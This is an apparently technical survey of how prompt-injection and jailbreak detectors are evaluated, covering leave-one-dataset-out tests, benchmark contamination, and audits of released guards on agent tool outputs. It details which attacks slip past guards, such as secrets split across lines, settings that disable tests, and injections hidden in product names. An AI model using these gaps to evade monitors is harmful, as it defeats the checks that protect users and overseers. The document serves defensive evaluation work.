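In one experiment, an agent tried to merge code into a protected branch, the main copy of a project that nobody may change without review. The policy required passing tests and an up-to-date approval from someone other than the last person to change the code. After developing the system on eight episodes, Zabolotnii hashed the policy, the code and the scoring program. A separate language model session then wrote 24 new episodes with 72 attempted actions, without seeing the code or the development episodes.

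Two new sessions of GPT-6 Sol labelled each attempt from the written policy and an anonymised history of events. Their labels agreed on all 72 attempts, with 30 to allow, 30 to send for review and 12 to block. Both the system and a baseline, a separately written program that applies the same policy, matched every label.

The perfect score is therefore no reason to prefer the new system to the baseline. The 72 attempts came from 24 episodes, so even if the episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of episodes with an error would be about 12%. Both judges were the same model and may have misread the policy in the same way. No episode led to a deferral, which is the required response when no reviewer is available. Zabolotnii also notes that the sessions shared a file system and that only their instructions kept them from looking at the hidden files.

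The test was also easy because scripts supplied the test results and the reviewers' responses. The system had to apply a written policy to new sequences of events, but it didn't have to find anything dangerous in raw text or code.

In a second experiment, Zabolotnii tested a guard that had to detect problems in the files a coding agent wants to write, such as forbidden locations, leaked secrets and attempts to disable tests. The guard let through 7 of 87 attacks he had assembled himself. After he added general rules to cover the gaps, it let through none. An earlier version of the collection had 280 cases, but they were mostly copies of one another.

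Zabolotnii then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the written policy and a public description of the three checks, and asked it to write new cases without seeing the guard or the earlier cases. The guard let through 35 of the 79 new attacks. He examined all 35 and found that two got through because of a fault in the test software, eleven used placeholder passwords that the guard ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way the guard was never meant to detect. The other 16 were real misses, which is 26% of the 62 attacks that the guard should have stopped, with an interval of 17% to 38%.

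The misses included passwords in database addresses or split across several lines, and settings that stopped a whole group of tests from running. Zabolotnii thinks the zero on his own cases measured the guard's vocabulary rather than its coverage.

These experiments can measure how much of a score came from tuning on known cases, once the testers have allowed for difficulty and chance. They can't make the test independent of the builders' idea of an attack. Quincozes and colleagues took their 42 new attacks from the same 14 types as the development set, and Codex worked from Zabolotnii's description of what his guard checks. If the builders never thought of a type of attack, it will probably be missing from both the guard and the held-out set, even if the files are hashed.

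## Experiments that leave out a whole data source in training

A guard's builders often pool several public attack datasets written by other people, train a detector on part of the pool and test it on the rest. A stricter experiment removes one whole dataset from training and tests the detector on that dataset alone. Comparing the two results shows how much of the detector's score depends on having seen other cases from the same source.

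### Why a random split of pooled datasets misleads

The usual method is cross-validation. The builders shuffle all the cases together, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. No test case appears in its own training data, but for almost every test case, that data includes hundreds of others from the same dataset.

Datasets differ in ways unrelated to danger. Office emails have headers, coding questions contain code, and generated attacks may share a stock phrase. A detector can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from, and if that dataset contains only attacks or only benign texts, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. Such datasets are common because people usually collect attacks and ordinary text separately. Recognising the dataset also helps when it contains both kinds of text in unequal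 numbers. If 95% of its texts are attacks, a detector that flags everything from it will be right 95% of the time.

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that random splits can give optimistic estimates and that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A random split estimates how well a detector will handle more text from the same sources, but a deployed guard processes emails, web pages and tool outputs from sources that are not in any of the datasets.

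### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out works as follows:

1. The builders collect K datasets and label every case as harmful or benign.
2. They set one dataset aside.
3. They train a new detector on the other K − 1 datasets, and use only those datasets to choose its threshold.
4. They score the detector on the whole of the dataset they set aside.
5. They return that dataset to the pool, set aside the next one, and repeat until they have left out each dataset once.

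If Dᵢ is the dataset left out and f₋ᵢ is the detector trained on all the others, the score for that round is

scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where M is any measure, such as accuracy or recall.

Suppose a builder has three datasets of 1,000 texts each: web pages that all contain injections, office emails that are all benign, and support tickets, half of which contain injections. One detector has learned only to recognise formats. It flags web pages, passes emails, labels tickets at random, and passes any format missing from its training data. A second detector looks for instructions addressed to the agent and is right 90% of the time on every dataset.

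| Test | Accuracy of the format detector | Accuracy of the instruction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three | 83% | 90% |
| Web pages left out | 0% | 90% |
| Emails left out | 100% | 90% |
| Tickets left out | 50% | 90% |
| Average with one left out | 50% | 90% |

The two detectors' scores differ by 7 points on the random split and by 40 points when a dataset is left out of training. The format detector still gets every email right when emails are left out, because it passes anything unfamiliar. Builders therefore need to report each dataset's score as well as the average.

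AUROC needs both attacks and benign cases, so it can't be computed for a dataset with only one class. Researchers can pool the scores from every round and compute a single AUROC, but each round trains a different detector, and one detector's scores may be higher overall than another's. Suppose one detector scores an attack 0.9 and a benign text 0.6, while another scores an attack 0.4 and a benign text 0.1. Each detector ranks its own pair correctly, giving an AUROC of 1.0. In the pooled scores, the second attack ranks below the first benign text, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

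Leaving out a data source requires retraining, so outsiders can't apply the method to a released guard unless they have its training data and code. Liu tested released detectors and directly measured how much their training data overlapped with the test cases.

### A test on 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies leave-one-dataset-out to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign, and six are mixed.

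The detectors are linear probes, which here compute a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained probes on four open models and compared ordinary cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | Pooled AUROC, one dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
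| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two AUROCs for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, an AUROC of 0.996 means a random benign text ranks above a random attack in about one of 250 comparisons. With an AUROC of 0.912, this happens in about one of 11.

For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer to read by comparing accuracy on the left-out datasets. Those scores are therefore probably a little too high, and the true gaps a little larger.

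Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new texts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training. These results are for Llama:

| Dataset | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (password extraction, all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
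| Qualifire (40% attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron (office emails, all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset (37% attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The deepset test has 116 texts and a margin of error of about 7 points, so its 2.5-point gap could be due to chance. SafeGuard's small gap could mean that the probe detects its attacks, or that another dataset in the pool closely resembles it.

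Every Enron email is benign, so any that the probe flags is a false positive. The probe flagged 0.8% of these emails when Enron was in its training data and 17.4% when it was left out. Most of the other emails in the pool contain attacks, so a probe trained without Enron may have learned to treat the email format itself as suspicious.

Some of the drop comes from thresholds. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for two of the mixed datasets and 0.73 for another, so the scores on different left-out datasets weren't on a common scale. Such a shift lowers the pooled AUROC, as in the example with two pairs, but recalibration might fix it. The probes also ranked texts poorly within some datasets: the AUROC on individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

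### Features that depend on one dataset

To check whether the datasets were easy to tell apart, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept. The dataset classifier was still 89.1% accurate on the original activations.

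Fomin then measured how much each feature's usefulness to the attack detector depended on a single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 when the builder leaves out each of three datasets in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, so its retention is the lowest, 0.10. Nearly all of its weight came from the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

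Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were about as common in attacks as in benign texts, so they mainly indicated which dataset a text came from. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in attacks, so they look like real signs of an attack until the right dataset is left out of training. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

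A feature with low retention may still be relevant to danger. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which is by far the larger of the two password-extraction datasets. This analysis counted the two separately, and the other has only 114 texts. Even a feature that correctly recognised requests for a password could lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because few such requests would remain in the training data.

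The shortcuts also don't explain the gap on their own. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carried much the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probes depend less on particular datasets, six on Llama and the last on Gemma:

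| Remedy | Change in overall score on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
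| Balance attacks and benign texts | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the method |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identified the dataset must also have helped to identify attacks. This is expected when some datasets contain only attacks, because any sign that a text comes from such a dataset is also evidence of an attack. The remedy raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of attacks (LLMail) and lowered it by 34.4 points on another (InjecAgent).

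Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings might exist. The first remedy was also unstable between training runs. Fomin did not test the simplest alternative, collecting benign and harmful texts from the same sources and in the same format so that the source no longer predicts the label.

### Does the gap come from the choice of datasets?

Pooling so many single-class datasets could have produced this result, so Fomin restricted the analysis to the six mixed datasets. The accuracy gap was 12.5 points across five of them, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its texts are attacks. Including it raised the gap to 41.1 points.

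Fomin doesn't say whether the training data still included the single-class datasets. The figures suggest that these probes were different from those in the main experiment. If the average was weighted by dataset size, their accuracy on BIPIA must have fallen by about 91 points, yet the main probes still got 63% of BIPIA right. The check answers the objection well if the new probes trained only on mixed datasets. Otherwise, they could still have learned shortcuts from the single-class datasets that failed on the mixed ones.

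Duplicates are another possible explanation. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them between benign datasets. These would raise the score on a left-out benign dataset, because some of its texts would remain in training as part of another dataset. Removing them would probably make the gap slightly larger.

Near copies within one dataset have the opposite effect, because a random split puts them in both the training and test data, which raises the cross-validation score. Fomin reports no split that keeps them together, so some of the 8.4-point gap may come from near copies, not from recognising a dataset's general style. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation on 16 public benchmarks, estimates the effect of near copies separately by repeating cross-validation with them grouped together.

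A third objection is that a left-out dataset may test a different task. Fomin's label "malicious" covers a request for bomb-making instructions, an attempt to extract a password and a command hidden in an email. An injection detector can reasonably ignore the bomb-making request. Datasets may also define "harmful" differently, so a detector could lose points for following the definition it learned in training. Fomin did not relabel the datasets to a common standard.

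### Leaving out a dataset or an attack category

Fomin's comparison between leaving out one dataset and leaving out its whole category gives some evidence on the third objection. If the probes fail on a left-out dataset because its type of attack is new to them, also removing every other dataset of that type should make a large difference when the type was still in the training data, and little difference when it was already missing.

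| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, AUROC fell by 8.4 points from cross-validation to a left-out dataset, and by another 2.8 points when a category was left out instead of a dataset. Most of the loss therefore occurred while other examples of the same category were still in training, which suggests that the category matters less than the source.

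Harmful requests are the exception. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, closely resemble each other in the model's activations, so training on either one had helped the probe detect the other. Even so, when Fomin left each dataset out of training separately, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench.

The category test is also weaker than it sounds. Fomin left out two of the six mixed datasets with their categories, WildJailbreak with the jailbreaks and BIPIA with the indirect injections. The other four are not in any of the table's categories, so they appear to have stayed in training in every round. At least two of them contain jailbreaks, so the probes probably still trained on jailbreaks in the round meant to exclude them. This may be why accuracy on jailbreaks fell by only one point.

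Leaving out a dataset tests whether a guard recognises a known type of attack in an unfamiliar collection, while leaving out a category tests whether it recognises an unfamiliar type, provided the builders remove every example of that type from the training data.

### Fomin's results on agent inputs

Most of Fomin's datasets contain chat prompts. Only three contain attacks in the kind of material an agent reads, and they supply about a quarter of the texts. BIPIA has instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, LLMail has them in emails, and InjecAgent has them in tool responses.

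When tested on datasets left out of its training, the Llama probe correctly classified 63.1% of examples in BIPIA, 71.4% in LLMail and 98.9% in InjecAgent. A detector that flagged everything would have scored about 95% on BIPIA and 100% on the other two, so these figures mean little without a false-positive rate on comparable benign material.

InjecAgent is the only dataset in the pool that presents text as a tool response, and it contains only attacks, so the pool has no benign texts in that format. A probe that flagged any text in an unfamiliar tool format would also get nearly 100%. Results on other models fit this explanation but don't prove it. The probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, and probes on two layers of Llama 3.3 70B caught 29% and 65%. Texts in a format that is new to a probe may fall on either side of its boundary by chance.

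Results on the other two datasets were similarly sensitive to the probe's design. Accuracy on BIPIA ranged from 7% to 63% depending on which layer of Llama the probe read. Accuracy on LLMail fell from 71% to 29% when Fomin read the activations a few tokens later. These results support the claim that cross-validation on pooled datasets overstates performance on agent inputs, but they don't reliably estimate how well a probe would protect an agent, because the pool lacks benign tool outputs.

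### Keeping related prompts together in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to prevent a random split from scattering related prompts across training and test data, a problem that leave-one-dataset-out handles only indirectly. They grouped each source example with its paraphrases and disguised versions before splitting the data, so that each group stayed in one part. The main collection has 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing.

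Shire and Kim then scored detectors separately on several other sets. The hard benign set contains harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. They took 872 of these from public collections and wrote the other 600. The obfuscated set contains attacks disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters or number substitutions. The shifted sets contain prompts from four professional fields and prompts rewritten in unfamiliar formats.

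They trained three detectors: a linear classifier that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The figures for the two language models are averages over five training runs.

| Test | Word counts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, F1 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| In-distribution, false positives | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Hard benign from public collections, false positives | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
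| Hard benign written for the test, false positives | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Obfuscated attacks, recall | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| New professional fields, F1 | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| New formats, false positives | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |

A single average would hide most of these differences. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.889 on new fields, but on code it caught only 43.5% of attacks, with few false alarms. On legal text it caught nearly all attacks but flagged about a quarter of benign prompts. That share varied widely between training runs.

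The high recall on obfuscated attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data contains the same kinds of disguise. The false-positive rates on new formats also need careful interpretation, because Shire and Kim made those prompts by reformatting hard benign ones that the detectors already flagged often. Wrapping them in JSON, a format common in tool outputs, still produced a false-positive rate of 71.9% for DeBERTa, and adding an official-looking prefix raised it to 91.8%.

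Keeping all prompts derived from the same source example on one side of the split didn't remove the link between source and label in PIDS-Bench. Apart from prompts generated from templates, the attacks and the benign prompts come from different collections. A language model also rewrote every benign prompt, while about half of the attacks come directly from public datasets. A detector could use these differences to do well on the in-distribution test.

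Extra training data can reduce false positives much more on prompts from the same source than on prompts from elsewhere. Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign prompts of the kind they had written themselves to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own hard benign test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on their own prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Adding between 100 and 419 prompts made no consistent difference to the false-positive rate on the public prompts.

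If the builders had tested only on prompts they wrote themselves, they would have concluded that the extra data had solved the problem. They wouldn't have seen the problem in the in-distribution F1 either, because it stayed at about 0.99 for DeBERTa.

Changing the threshold didn't help much. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each detector, keeping only those with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the in-distribution test. DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate on the public hard benign prompts still averaged 22.6%. In the run they examined, about a third of all the hard benign prompts scored above 0.9, so these were high-confidence errors.

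DeBERTa's false-positive rate also varied between public collections, from 4.7% on Dolly to 18.3% on OpenAssistant and 37.0% on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The training data included paraphrases of other prompts from Dolly and OpenAssistant, but nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This familiarity may have lowered the rate on the first two, but the collections also differ in content. Prompts with phrases such as "act as a" were wrongly flagged 59.1% of the time, against 24.7% for the rest, and such phrasing had a larger effect than the choice of collection. Shire and Kim say that retraining with each source left out would be the direct test, but they have not run it.

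PIDS-Bench consists entirely of single English prompts. Some attacks imitate tool calls and some formats imitate tool outputs, but no detector in these tests screened the output of a working agent's tools.

### When the best detector changes with the test set

To choose between detectors, we need their ranking to hold on new data, even if all their scores fall. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested this on chat prompts. They trained detectors on a pool of three datasets, then evaluated them on held-out prompts from that pool and on three datasets from other sources.

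The training pool combines AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's injection dataset. It has 992 prompts, of which 694 are for training, 149 for choosing the threshold and 149 for testing. The three outside sets are:

- HarmBench attacks with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, 768 prompts in all.
- Injections from a public collection with benign prompts from NotInject, 678 in all. NotInject's prompts contain words typical of attacks, which makes them hard benign cases.
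- The Qualifire injection benchmark, with 3,986 prompts.

Each outside set is half attacks and half benign examples. Akinrele and Gowda did not use these sets to design features, train detectors or choose thresholds. They repeated the experiment with three random splits of the training pool.

The table shows results for four of their detectors. One counts words and word pairs, and another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other two, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are small language models trained for the task. Each cell gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts, followed by recall at 1% false positives.

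| Test set | Word counts | Embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pool as training | 0.60 / 28% | 0.83 / 51% | 0.95 / 55% | 0.93 / 74% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.50 / 11% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.75 / 44% | 0.75 / 34% |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.81 / 23% | 0.61 / 1% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.73 / 35% |
| Qualifire | 0.67 / 4% | 0.72 / 6% | 0.64 / 10% | 0.64 / 10% |

Ranked by macro-F1, the word-count detector is last on the familiar pool but first on the set with NotInject. RoBERTa, the best on the familiar pool, is third on that set. Choosing a detector by its score on the familiar pool would have worked well for the HarmBench set but badly for the other two.

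The reversal on the NotInject set is probably due more to that set than to any general property of word counts. All of its attacks come from one collection and all of its benign prompts from another, so differences in vocabulary between the collections may be enough to distinguish attacks from benign prompts. Akinrele and Gowda also attribute the result to regularities in the dataset.

Adding hand-written checks for suspicious phrases to the word-count detector shows that its advantage was unstable. The checks raised its macro-F1 on the familiar pool from 0.60 to 0.64, but on the NotInject set they lowered macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62 and recall at 1% false positives from 23% to 1%. The checks made the detector flag NotInject's harmless prompts, which were deliberately written to contain suspicious phrases.

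On Qualifire, the detectors' ranking changes mainly because of the thresholds. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC of the four detectors, 0.84 against 0.80 for embeddings, but a lower macro-F1. Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold on a validation set of 149 prompts, only 41 of them benign, and the thresholds didn't transfer well.

At 1% false positives, one of the two trained language models leads on every set, although the two are almost level on Qualifire. The ranking is therefore more stable at this false-positive rate than it is by macro-F1. But these recall figures depend on a threshold chosen afterwards using each test set, which a deployed guard could not do. They also rest on very few benign prompts: the familiar test has 40, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and the NotInject set has 339, which allows three. DeBERTa's 35% recall on NotInject had a standard deviation of 19 points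 across the three training splits, so its lead over the word-count detector there is uncertain.

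## Outside tests of released guards

Anyone can download a released guard and test it, but outsiders usually don't know which texts its builders trained it on. Public benchmarks are a convenient source of training data, so a test on one may only reuse texts from the guard's development set. Liu tested fifteen released injection detectors, and only two, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, come with enough information for an outsider to check their training data. For the others, Liu had only the short descriptions that developers publish with a model.

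Without the training data, an outsider can't prove that a test is held out. Several substitutes rule out some kinds of overlap:

| Substitute | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Write new cases and keep them private | Copies of the test in the training data | The new cases may be harder or of a different kind |
| Put known attacks into a new input format | Recognition of a familiar format | The guard may still know the attack strings |
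| Search the published training data | Exact copies | Paraphrases and unpublished data |
| Use a judge whose training ended before the benchmark appeared | That judge's memory of the benchmark | The result says nothing about what other guards have seen |
| Use attack types published after the guard's release | Training on those attacks | New types may resemble old ones |

### Replaying correct tool calls

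To test detectors on the tool outputs that an agent reads, Liu needed outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, in an environment with no attacks, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks.

For the attacks, Liu replayed the same calls with an injection in every place where AgentDojo lets an attacker write. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run and benign if it was the same.

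Liu first tried a simpler method, which was to search each output for the exact text of the attack. This failed because AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, a text format for structured data, which wraps long lines. The search therefore labelled every output with AgentDojo's standard attack as benign, and each correct detection of those attacks would have counted as a false positive.

Replaying three attack templates gave 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones, which implies 144 and 195 per template. An output labelled benign is identical to the clean version, so the 585 are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% false-positive limit therefore allows false alarms on only one or two distinct outputs, and a few unusual benign outputs can change the threshold substantially. At this limit, one LLM judge caught 55.3% of the injections, with a confidence interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes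 the wide interval to a few benign outputs with high scores.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs that differed from AgentDojo's in tools, format and attack wording. The last test set, from BIPIA, contained 1,200 clean emails, tables and code answers, and 2,435 versions with attacks.

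### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

ProtectAI v2, a small classifier from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the clean AgentDojo outputs. If the system halted at every flag, these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

The second figure is much higher because each task has about 3.5 tool outputs (339 divided by 97). The earlier formula for documents with many windows also applies here. With a 30.1% chance of a false alarm on each output, it gives 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5, or 71%, close to what Liu measured.

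The formula is less accurate when false alarms cluster in the same tasks. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 (31.9%) but would have stopped only 53.6% of tasks. Testers therefore need to count stopped tasks directly. The formula is still useful for estimating how many longer tasks a guard would stop. A guard with a false-positive rate of 1% would stop about 3.5% of tasks the length of AgentDojo's, but about 39% of tasks with 50 outputs.

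ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of the clean outputs from τ-bench but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem.

### Rankings that do not transfer

Liu tested the fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on all three benchmarks. The table shows recall at 1% false positives for some of them, followed by the false-positive rate on clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold.

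| Guard | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
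| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Judge, Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | – | 4.4% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | – | 5.4% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put every pair of detectors in the same order and 0 when they agree and disagree on equal numbers of pairs. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so the BIPIA ranking was no help in predicting the AgentDojo one. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could be due to chance with fifteen detectors.

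False-positive rates transferred much better. Their rank correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors had the same order on both benchmarks. A team can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from another agent's clean outputs, though the rates can still differ a lot, as Prismor's did.

Liu set the 1% thresholds on the same benign outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. The attacks also used fixed templates, and Liu treats the recall figures as upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would evade it more often.

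The benchmarks also differ in their attackers' goals. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. Some of BIPIA's only ask the model to do an unrelated harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best guard caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%. Some of the disagreement between BIPIA and AgentDojo may therefore come from different definitions of an injection. *Confidently Wrong* also uses BIPIA, but leaves out instructions such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to give them low scores.

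### Searching the training data

Liu's search of PIGuard's published training data explains the guard's high score on BIPIA. The search covered the attack strings in both the training and test halves of BIPIA. It looked for the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 characters of each clean document, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing.

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
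|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| Text and code attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code answers | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

In all, the training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Training on the training half of a benchmark is normal practice, and PIGuard's score of 95.1% comes only from test-half attacks. Its score on both halves together was 97.9%, so excluding the training-half attacks made little difference. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. The score shows that PIGuard can detect new attacks from a familiar source, much like a score on a random split.

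The same data had already skewed an outside comparison. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (Liu, Mozilla.ai, November 2025) compared nine open guardrails and concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. The testers were independent of PIGuard's builders, but they used test material related to PIGuard's training data.

Liu's audit also allowed a test of whether training on an attack's wording helps a detector catch it in a new context. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts, each paired with a generic task sentence. In τ-bench, InjecAgent's instructions appeared inside product names in structured tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other nine.

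If PIGuard's recall came from memorised attack strings, the first figure should have been clearly higher. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs mattered more than the attack strings. However, the comparison is small, as the published percentages imply that only about 95 outputs carried an unfamiliar attack. If the outputs were independent, the 3.7-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The true margin is wider because those 95 outputs contain only nine different attacks. The nine might also be easier to detect, and testing a second detector trained on none of the 62 would help to check this.

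Results for Horizon-Labs also support Liu's conclusion. Its developers release the script that assembles its training data, which includes five public datasets with attacks in documents or tool outputs. Liu searched those five and found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates. Horizon-Labs still had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, whose text is similar in form to its training data. Prismor, which was trained on two collections of prompts, did well on AgentDojo, where attacks address the model directly as a prompt does, but poorly on τ-bench.

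These comparisons can't isolate the effect of form, because the detectors also differ in architecture, size and amount of training data. Liu's search finds only exact text, so finding no matches is weaker evidence than finding some.

### Changing only the format

Liu tested the effect of form more directly by removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and keeping the values. PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while recall barely changed (73.1% before and 74.3% after). PIGuard had therefore been flagging many ordinary records because of their formatting. But formatting was not its only problem, since even without the field names it caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

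*Confidently Wrong* tested ProtectAI v2 on the same instructions presented alone and inside harmless documents. The instructions asked for things like a translation or a different encoding, and contained no harmful words. Their average attack score was 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside documents.

The experiment also tested whether length caused the drop by surrounding the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. ProtectAI v2's average score was 0.007 with coherent text and 0.600 with padding, so it was responding to the kind of surrounding text rather than the amount.

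Outsiders can also get misleading results by running a guard in a format its developers didn't intend. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's clean outputs when they were labelled "other", but 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. Liu ran each detector according to its developers' documentation, including the context length and the way it splits long texts.

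### Newly written prompts

If an outsider writes new prompts and keeps them private, no existing guard can have been trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released guards, which screen chat messages for harmful requests, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%, a drop of 57.2 points.

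Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The first difficulty is that harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set (500 of 1,300) but only 7% of the new one (10 of 145). A guard that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of about 32 points, without having memorised anything.

The published accuracies and prompt counts allow an estimate of the gap on harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

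| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Published gap | Gap on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
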